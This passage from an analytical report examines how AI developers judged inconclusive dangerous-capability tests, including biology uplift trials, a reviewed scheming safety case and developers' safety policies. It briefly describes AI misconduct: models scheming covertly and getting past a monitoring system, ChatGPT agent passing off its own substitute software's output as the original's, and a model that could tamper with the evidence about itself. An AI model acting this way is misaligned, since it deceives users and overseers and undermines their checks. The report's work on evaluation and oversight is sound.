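| At least twice the success rate | About 13% | Act | Don't act |
| At least five times the success rate | Below 0.1% | Don't act | Don't act |

A company that worries about a doubling should therefore take precautions if it has the low threshold, even though the trial's main result was negative. A company with the high threshold should not take them, though it also lacks proof that the models are safe.

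How large an effect must be to matter depends on how much it would raise the risk of an attack or accident. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, forecasters associated a fivefold effect in a future trial with a doubled likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. If they are right, this trial is fairly good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not double that risk by helping novices in the laboratory. But the forecasters were guessing about something nobody has measured, and a company might want to act on a smaller increase.

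The trial may also be a poor guide to what people can do with newer models. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. Of the 56 people in the group with models who had seemed to choose the right materials for assembling DNA, only 29 had used a combination and a method that could have worked. Many of the 56 had requested wrong materials along with the right ones and then used the wrong ones. Only 12 of the 56 succeeded, which had suggested that a lack of practical skill was the main obstacle, but the success rate at the practical step could have been as high as 41% (12 of 29).

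Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models had often given bad advice, and that models from 2026 no longer made several of the same mistakes. A new trial would therefore probably find a larger effect, although we can't tell how large. Novices could still fail at the later steps, and a real attacker could also fail to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, which the trial did not require.

### Weighing the evidence for Google DeepMind's claim

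The external reviewers of Google DeepMind's argument assessed a different kind of negative result. In a structured argument, which engineers call a safety case, the company argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend). It argued that a model would need both situational awareness (a working knowledge of its own circumstances) and stealth equal to that of the most skilled humans, then used tests to argue that Gemini lacked at least one.

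The six reviewers, who published their findings in April 2026, used confirmation theory to weigh the test results. For each claim, they asked whether the evidence was more likely if the claim was true than if it was false, the comparison a likelihood ratio expresses. They considered whether the tasks represented the ability being tested, whether the model had clearly done badly on them, and whether the result would carry over to real use.

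The reviewers found moderate support for the claim that Gemini did not reliably show top human-level stealth on Google DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked such stealth in deployment. Only two of the five stealth tests gave meaningful support, one in which the model had to cover its tracks and one in which it had to get past a monitoring system. The reviewers counted two others as weak evidence against the claim. One of these tested influence over people's decisions, and models had swayed people 35 to 56% of the time without detection.

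The reviewers reached the same verdict on situational awareness, finding moderate support for the claim about the tests and weak support for the claim about deployment. Nine of the eleven tests depended on the model noticing that it had to change a configuration file, so the reviewers thought the eleven amounted to about three different tests. A model that understood its situation well could also fail them because it was bad at using tools.

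The reviewers decided not to publish numerical estimates because the probabilities were highly subjective, the pieces of evidence overlapped, and adding up scores could not settle the main disputes, which were about whether the tasks represented real scheming. They found the exercise valuable because it made them examine the evidence from different angles, but called its outputs "not directly useful".

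Suppose a model without awareness is twice as likely to fail each awareness test as a model with it. The combined likelihood ratio in favour of the model lacking awareness would be 2,048 if reviewers counted eleven independent failures, but only 8 if they counted three. The estimate would depend far more on how the reviewers counted the tests than on what the model did.

Rough numbers can still help with a particular decision. Someone who starts with a 30% probability of danger needs evidence about 4.3 times as probable from a safe model as from a dangerous one to bring that probability below 9.1%. Ratios of 8 and 2,048 are both high enough, so that person needn't choose between them. But both ratios describe the model's performance on the tests. If the evidence supports the claim about deployment only weakly, with a ratio of 1.5, the probability of danger falls only to 22%, and the company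 should not treat the danger as ruled out.

The reviewers noted that engineers usually have to show a failure probability of around one in a billion for systems that could cause severe harm, and that no known method can do this by testing behaviour alone. By the 3/n rule, showing it through testing would take about three billion trials without a failure. The reviewers also set out to show that the model was unsafe to deploy, to counter developers' bias towards their own arguments, although it was unclear whether Google DeepMind had used the safety case in deciding to deploy it. Their high standard is appropriate for a deployment decision but harsh for exploratory research.

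They also questioned whether severe harm requires such stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted 8.5 million Windows computers, though nobody had hidden anything. If an AI model with access to similar systems could do as much damage by mistake, even perfect tests of stealth would not rule out such harm.

### What readers need from a model report

Outsiders can assess a test only if the developer describes it. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks, which they developed with advice from 23 experts in government, companies, universities and civil society. It asks developers to state, among other things:

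- which results would rule a dangerous capability in or out
- how many questions the test contained and how the graders scored the answers
- which version of the model the testers used, and whether its safeguards were on
- how they tried to draw out its best performance
- how uncertain the scores are and how people did on the same questions
- what evidence would prove the developer's conclusion wrong, and whether it said so in advance
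- how long staff had to interpret the results before the launch

Some of these details could help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers leave them out of the public report, show them to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from that body.

They proposed the standard partly because model reports often omit basic details of method, a criticism for which they cite several earlier papers. In OpenAI's report on o3, for example, readers need to know exactly how the company changed a public biology benchmark from multiple-choice to open-ended questions. The change made the benchmark harder and more realistic, but without those details readers can't compare the score with other models' scores on the original.

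More recent evidence is mixed. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case called it unusually explicit compared with most public arguments for deploying a leading model, and praised the company for publishing its tests. STREAM does not cover tests for scheming, but many of its questions apply to them, and Google DeepMind answered some of them poorly. It compared the model with very few people, described its own pass marks as somewhat arbitrary, and didn't make clear whether its claim covered the model alone or the model with tools and memory.

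STREAM grades how developers report a test, so a developer could score well on it after running a poor test. But readers who know that a model failed all 20 independent trials can calculate that its success rate could still be as high as 14%. If they also know that the safeguards were on, they can see that the safeguards may have caused the failures, rather than a lack of ability.

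## How AI developers acted on inconclusive results

When tests don't show whether a model is dangerous, the developer usually turns to its own safety policy. A few words in that policy about inconclusive results can then determine whether the model gets stronger safeguards.

### The words that trigger safeguards

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in force from May 2025 to February 2026, set capability thresholds for automated AI research and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reached the lower of the two weapons thresholds if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it. Such a model then needed AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, which protect against misuse and against theft by criminals and other non-state attackers.

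Anthropic promised to "act as though the model has surpassed" the threshold unless it could show that the model was "sufficiently below" it. Under this rule-out trigger, Anthropic had to add the safeguards even if it had not found that the model had this ability. In a footnote, it warned that it might be unable to rule out a danger for a long time even though its models were not demonstrably close to the threshold.

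Anthropic's policy set a demanding standard, at least on paper, for ruling out a danger. The company had to identify the most likely ways a model could cause harm and produce "strong evidence" that the model lacked the necessary skills. It also had to show that researchers with an attacker's resources could not get useful results from the model, and to forecast how far additional training might change this. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, decided whether the evidence was good enough, so the company that had to provide the evidence also judged it.

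OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability levels, High and Critical. In biology, a model is High if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. It is Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can make a biological threat without human help once someone connects it to the right equipment. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a High model, and during development for a Critical one.

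Because these duties begin when a model reaches a level, the framework reads as a rule-in trigger, but it doesn't specify how sure OpenAI must be that the model has reached it. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a "holistic judgment" from all the evidence and sends a recommendation to the company's leaders. The text would allow the group to require near-certainty or to act on a suspicion. Once a model counts as High, the burden of proof shifts, and the group should recommend release only if it is confident that the safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk.

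Both companies also set early-warning levels below the dangerous one. OpenAI's "indicative thresholds" are test scores, chosen in advance, that suggest a model may have reached High or Critical. The group may decide that a model scoring below them needs no further action, and it can order slower, more expensive studies, such as laboratory trials, for one that scores higher. Google DeepMind looks for weaker abilities that should appear before the dangerous ones.

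Anthropic's 2025 policy used a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours as an early warning for its two AI research thresholds. Anthropic could assume that a model was below both thresholds if it could not complete these tasks. Once a model could, the company had to start testing for the thresholds themselves, and it aimed to have ASL-3 security ready or nearly ready by then.

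Weak evidence can set off an early warning without doing much harm, since the first response is usually another test. But when every new model sets off the warning, the company no longer learns anything from it and needs a harder test, which it may not have.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July 2026, uses different words for different dangers.

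| Policy | What triggers a response | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | Anthropic is "unable to make the required showing" that a model is below a threshold | Rule-out |
| OpenAI, 2025 | OpenAI judges that a model has reached High or Critical | Rule-in |
| Anthropic, 2026, on automated research | "if we determine that" models could replace its research staff, or that progress has sped up dramatically | Rule-in |
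| Anthropic, 2026, on sabotage by AI systems | It is "plausible" that the systems could carry out sabotage that makes a catastrophe much more likely | Close to rule-out |

The sabotage threshold depends on what is plausible, which takes little evidence to establish, so it covers doubtful cases. The threshold for automated research doesn't cover them, and this affects when Anthropic must get an outside review of its risk reports. A review is compulsory only if Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed the automated research threshold and Anthropic has also removed important information from the public report. If the company is unsure whether a model has crossed it, no review is required, although its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which receives the reports, can ask for one.

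### Three decisions in 2025

When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, it reported that several biology tests indicated its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. The tests also showed that o3 could help experts plan how to reproduce such a threat. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decided that o3 was below the High threshold. OpenAI still added some protections and began to invest more in safeguards because it expected a model to reach that threshold soon. In June, its head of safety systems told Axios that he expected some of o3's successors to reach it (*OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent*, 2025).

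OpenAI's decision would have been hard to defend under Anthropic's policy. Anthropic would have had to treat o3 as dangerous on the same test results, because a model on the cusp of a threshold can hardly be "sufficiently below" it.

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, although it had not determined whether the model needed them. It had ruled out the need for them with its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, but warned that models in the near future might require them. Anthropic described the decision on Opus 4 as erring on the side of caution, and said it might remove or adjust the safeguards if it later found that the model was below the threshold for requiring them.

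The safeguards included classifiers, programs that check what users ask and what the model answers, and block a narrow range of material about weapons. Anthropic also used more than 100 security controls, including a limit on how fast data can leave the computers that hold the model's weights. Because the weights take up so much space, a thief would need a long time to copy them out under this limit, which gives the company a better chance of noticing.

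Two months later, in July 2025, OpenAI made a similar choice when it released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks for a user. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) said that OpenAI did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but would treat the model as High as a precaution.

The new model scored about the same as o3 on the main written tests. The table compares the results OpenAI reported when it launched each model, for versions that could browse the web and rarely refused requests.

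| Test | Human scores | o3 | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | Average person tested: 40% | Above 40% | Above 40%, but no higher than earlier models |
| Correcting laboratory protocols | Median expert: 42% | 43% | Below 42% |
| Practical knowledge that specialists seldom write down | 80th-percentile expert: 63%; experts' consensus: 80% | Between 63% and 80% | Between 63% and 80% |

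On the second test, ChatGPT agent still had the best score in its report because o3's score had fallen after OpenAI removed some questions whose answers might have leaked online.

Other evidence was more worrying. SecureBio, an organisation that tests models for biological risks, gave ChatGPT agent ten very hard questions that required searching the scientific literature. It answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. The test was small, and SecureBio had picked questions that o3 usually got wrong. A model with a 15% chance of answering each question correctly would still get four or more right about 5% of the time. SecureBio also found that ChatGPT agent could handle longer requests in one go and was better at identifying practical ways to cause harm.

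OpenAI invited seven experts to use the model for three to five hours each. The experts saw substantial potential for it to help people, particularly graduate students and researchers with some laboratory experience. But they thought beginners would still need practical skills, and that the model's mistakes could set even a semi-experienced person back by months. In SecureBio's tests, the model failed to install a piece of biological design software, wrote its own substitute, and presented the substitute's output as the original software's.

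OpenAI explained that each recent improvement might look minor on its own, but together they could push a model over the threshold. This is a good reason for caution. Suppose a novice's chance of success rises by three percentage points with each new model. Small trials comparing each model with the one before would probably never find a significant difference, even though five releases would add 15 points.

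The evidence had probably become somewhat stronger between April and July, but OpenAI had also had three more months to prepare. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* described putting protections in place while still investing in laboratory studies of novices. Under the cost rule, having safeguards ready is a legitimate reason to act on weaker evidence, because a false alarm then does less harm. But it has no bearing on whether a model is dangerous. If a company calls a model High only once it has safeguards ready, readers can't tell whether the model changed or only the company's preparations. OpenAI could have avoided this by giving a rough probability for both models.

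### Claude Opus 4.6

In February 2026 OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, as High in cybersecurity, again as a precaution. The same month Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 without treating it as having crossed two thresholds, although it found them hard to rule out.

Anthropic's lower AI research threshold is the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic who works remotely. Anthropic could easily have ruled this out for Opus 4.6 if the model had scored below certain levels on its tests, but it reported that the model had roughly reached them. On one automated test, an experimental scaffold, the software around a model that lets it plan and use tools, more than doubled the model's performance. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on its staff's impressions, including a survey of 16 employees. It reported that none of them believed Opus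 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher with the scaffolds available then or soon, though some thought it could with a sufficiently powerful one.

The other was the higher weapons threshold, the ability to give substantial help to the weapons programme of a moderately well-resourced state. Opus 4.6 did better than earlier models on a range of biology tasks. But in a trial with experts it was slightly less helpful than its predecessor, Opus 4.5, and it still made errors that would have ruined the procedures. Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that this was "less clear" than it would have liked, partly because it had limited access to information about the people who might build such weapons.

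Anthropic repeated a warning from its previous release that "confidently ruling out these thresholds is becoming increasingly difficult". It also disclosed that its staff, short of time, had used Opus 4.6 to fix the software used to test the model. A model with hidden aims could in principle have tampered with the evidence about itself, but Anthropic found no sign of such aims and did not think the risk was significant.

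A mistake in the weapons finding would have mattered more than a mistake in the AI research finding. A model over the lower AI research threshold needed ASL-3 security, which Opus 4.6 already had, and a written case that Anthropic had reduced the risk from models pursuing harmful goals. Anthropic (2026) published such a report on 10 February, shortly after releasing the model, because it did not want to rely only on assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". In it, Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible". So even if Anthropic was wrong about AI research, it had already done most of what its policy required. But a model over the higher weapons threshold was expected to need ASL-4 safeguards, which Anthropic had not yet defined, so a mistake about weapons would have left a gap in the model's safeguards.

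METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) later examined Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research, and found serious faults in the staff survey. The lowest possible answer to the most important question was "Unlikely", which the survey defined as less than a 50% chance within three months, so all 16 people could have given that answer even if they put the chance at 40%.

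Five of the 16 staff surveyed had first given a different answer. When Anthropic followed up, they explained that they had been thinking of another threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR learned that one of the five never directly answered the question. METR thought that following up only with people whose answers implied more risk could bias the result, though it saw no sign of strong pressure in this case. The survey's title and wording may also have encouraged staff to rule out the danger.

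METR also questioned the threshold itself. Models might run all the experiments while people still chose the research direction. That would fall short of full automation, but it could speed up AI progress enough to be dangerous.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of use of Opus 4.6 without any credible report of it automating an important field of research. Much of this evidence appeared after the release, so it supports Anthropic's conclusion better than it supports the decision to release the model in February. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review but let it appear without redactions, which if anything makes the criticism more credible.

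### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that its GPT-6 Astra model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and on 1 September it classified the model as Critical. The August statement was worded as if duties applied once a developer could not rule out that a model had reached a level, although OpenAI's 2025 framework imposes duties on models that do reach one.

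This wording matters more at Critical than at High. A developer that waits for proof before calling a model High can still delay its release while investigating. But the dangers at the Critical level begin before release, when staff are training the model and using it inside the company. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI also had to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified suitable safeguards. A premature finding could therefore halt development unnecessarily, which gave the company a reason to put the finding off.

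In September 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached its lower chemical and biological threshold but not the higher one. In the July version of its policy, the lower threshold concerns helping people with basic training make known weapons. The higher one concerns replacing the scarce experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon that could cause as much harm as COVID-19. As models improve, the evidence about one threshold may become clear while the evidence about the next becomes inconclusive.

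### The zone of ambiguity

Anthropic replaced its 2025 policy two weeks after its report on sabotage. Anthropic (2026) explained the change by describing a "zone of ambiguity" in which a model has clearly come close to a threshold but nobody can say whether it has crossed it. Anthropic's models now passed most of the biology tests that staff could run quickly, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests was not a strong argument that the risk was high. A large laboratory trial that Anthropic supported still gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available by the time anyone finishes such a study.

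Anthropic's rule-out trigger worked fairly well inside the company. It led Anthropic to build better classifiers and to apply ASL-3 safeguards to models that might have needed them, at what the company called reasonable cost. Anthropic had also hoped that crossing a threshold would give it evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act, but its uncertainty about whether models had crossed one made "a weak external case" for action.

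The cost rule helps explain the difference. In the earlier example, a flag from the good test raised the probability of danger from 5% to 19%, above the 9.1% threshold for safeguards. A government that started at 1% would reach only 4.3% after the same flag. It could accept the company's test and cost estimates and still reasonably decline to act.

When a company takes a precaution on weak evidence, outsiders learn little from it about whether the model is dangerous. If a company adds safeguards every time the good test flags a model, about four in five of the flagged models will be harmless, so an outsider who knows only that the company added safeguards should put the probability of danger at 19%. If the company waited for two independent flags, the outsider could infer a probability of 52%, but more dangerous models would go without safeguards. A company can avoid this tradeoff by publishing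 its evidence and its estimate of the risk, not just the level it assigned to the model.

Anthropic's new policy requires the company to publish a risk report every three to six months. Each report must explain how a model's abilities, the likely threats and the safeguards fit together, and why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. The company must also publish a roadmap of safety goals and grade its own progress, although the goals are not binding.

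The biggest change in version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) was to separate what Anthropic will do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Under the new policy, Anthropic still promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for the weapons thresholds. It now recommends that all developers make "a strong argument" that their models won't make catastrophe significantly more likely, but it does not promise to meet this stricter standard alone.

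Anthropic gave three reasons for the change: the zone of ambiguity, a political climate hostile to regulation, and the concern that one company may be unable to build the safeguards needed at higher levels. For the third reason, it cited a RAND report that called security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible". It also argued that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace.

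That last argument has some merit, since the cost rule raises the threshold when a rival's model would do some of the harm anyway. But a company in a race may easily overestimate what its rivals would do, so it matters a great deal what evidence it must have about them.

Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model only in certain situations, one of which requires "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon develop such a model. Companies keep their plans secret, so Anthropic will often lack this evidence, and then this part of the promise does not apply. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but does not commit to doing so.

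OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones, but only after OpenAI has "rigorously" confirmed this. It must also admit publicly that it is relaxing them, judge that doing so won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the competitor. If the evidence about rivals is unclear, OpenAI must keep its safeguards, whereas Anthropic's promise to delay lapses. OpenAI's rule seems better on this point because the company that wants to do less has to supply the evidence.

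### Objections to the decisions

The AI safety writer Zach Stein-Perlman objected in 2025 that developers' reports did not support their claims that their models were safe. In the o3 report, for example, OpenAI included human experts' scores for comparison, and o3 beat some of them. But the report does not give the biology scores that would have led OpenAI to rate the model High, so readers can't check whether the decision followed from the results.

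OpenAI could answer that good marks on written questions don't show that a novice could succeed in a laboratory. The trial by Hong and colleagues later gave this some support, since mid-2025 models did not clearly help novices complete the main sequence of tasks. But good marks on written questions don't show that a model is safe either, so nobody knew whether o3 had reached the High threshold. Under a rule-in trigger, that uncertainty allowed OpenAI to release o3 without High safeguards, but OpenAI could not claim to have shown that the model was below High.

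A company could also reply that its strongest evidence is confidential. That is sometimes true, and publishing detailed biology results could help an attacker. But METR saw confidential material about Opus 4.6 and still found that it needed evidence from outside Anthropic. The reply would be more convincing if companies routinely let independent experts review all the evidence before a release and publish their conclusions.

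In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepted that Anthropic was right to release the model with ASL-3 safeguards, but thought its system for making such decisions had "broken down". He complained that the formal tests no longer revealed much and that the company was relying on general impressions. He also thought every other developer's system was worse. Anthropic's openness about its doubts probably makes it easier to criticize than a company that reports a confident conclusion and leaves out the survey.

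Others may object that developers are too cautious. Anthropic admitted that its classifiers use extra computing power and could still block some legitimate questions. Even an accurate filter can block far more harmless requests than dangerous ones. If 100 out of a million biology questions are dangerous, a filter that stops 95% of those and 0.5% of the rest would block 95 dangerous questions and about 5,000 harmless ones. Many of the harmless questions would come from students and researchers, some of whom might be working on vaccines.

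To block fewer harmless questions, Anthropic designed the classifiers to stop long, detailed help with making a weapon rather than single facts that anyone can look up, such as the chemical formula for sarin. It can also exempt trusted users. In this example, the filter makes sense if stopping a dangerous question does at least 53 times as much good as blocking a harmless one does harm. A blocked researcher can often rephrase the question or look elsewhere, so stopping one dangerous question could easily justify blocking thousands of harmless ones.

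The more serious worry is that provisional safeguards become permanent. In May 2025 Anthropic said it might remove them from Opus 4 if it could show that the model was below the threshold. By February 2026 it could no longer make a strong argument that the biological risk from its models was low, and its policy now is to maintain or improve the safeguards. Keeping them is probably right for newer models. But the arrival of a new model doesn't make an old one more dangerous, and a company can't learn whether its initial concern about the old model was mistaken unless it retests that model.

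### The two legal rules applied to AI results

The scintilla rule and the reasonable-inference standard were made for trials, so they apply to AI tests only by analogy. The analogy is useful because both rules address how much evidence short of proof should count, which the developers' policies leave vague.

If the burden of proof is on whoever says ChatGPT agent is dangerous, the scintilla rule would still require OpenAI to treat the model as High, because any relevant evidence is enough. OpenAI would also have had to treat o3 as High, and even the much weaker GPT-4o, which also beat the average human score on the virology test. Because the rule would classify every recent model as High, it doesn't help decide which of them need safeguards.

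The reasonable-inference standard is met if a reasonable person could conclude from the evidence that the model met OpenAI's definition of High. Under that definition, a novice is "anyone with a basic relevant technical background", and the model is compared with the tools available in 2021. The experts thought the model could substantially help graduate students, many of whom would be novices in this sense. They also described errors that could delay a user by months, but a judge would leave it to a jury to weigh the errors against the help. A reasonable person could probably have concluded either that the model was High or that it was not.

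On this reading, OpenAI had stronger evidence than its talk of precaution suggests. No civil court would require "definitive evidence", and a company that normally declines to act without it will miss many dangers that a reasonable person would have inferred.

Opus 4.6 is a harder case because Anthropic's 2025 policy required the company to show that the model was below the AI research threshold. If a scintilla of evidence were enough for that, a single failed task would clear almost any model. Such a low standard protects the public when the public has to prove danger, but puts it at risk when the developer has to prove safety.

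Under the stricter standard, a reasonable person could infer from the staff's answers and the model's mistakes that Opus 4.6 could not replace a researcher. But a reasonable person might also infer the opposite from the five original answers and the test on which a better scaffold doubled the model's performance. A judge required to read the evidence generously could not ignore those answers just because the employees later revised them. In court, a jury would decide between these readings. Anthropic had no jury, and its policy required "strong evidence" of safety, which is more than an inference a reasonable person could draw.

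The lax rule is better used to decide when to investigate. Any relevant sign of danger could require a closer study by people outside the company, while safeguards would depend on a probability threshold set by weighing the harm of adding unneeded safeguards against the harm of omitting needed ones. For Opus 4.6, the five original answers would have led to a new survey before the release, run by someone other than Anthropic, with finer answer choices and neutral wording.
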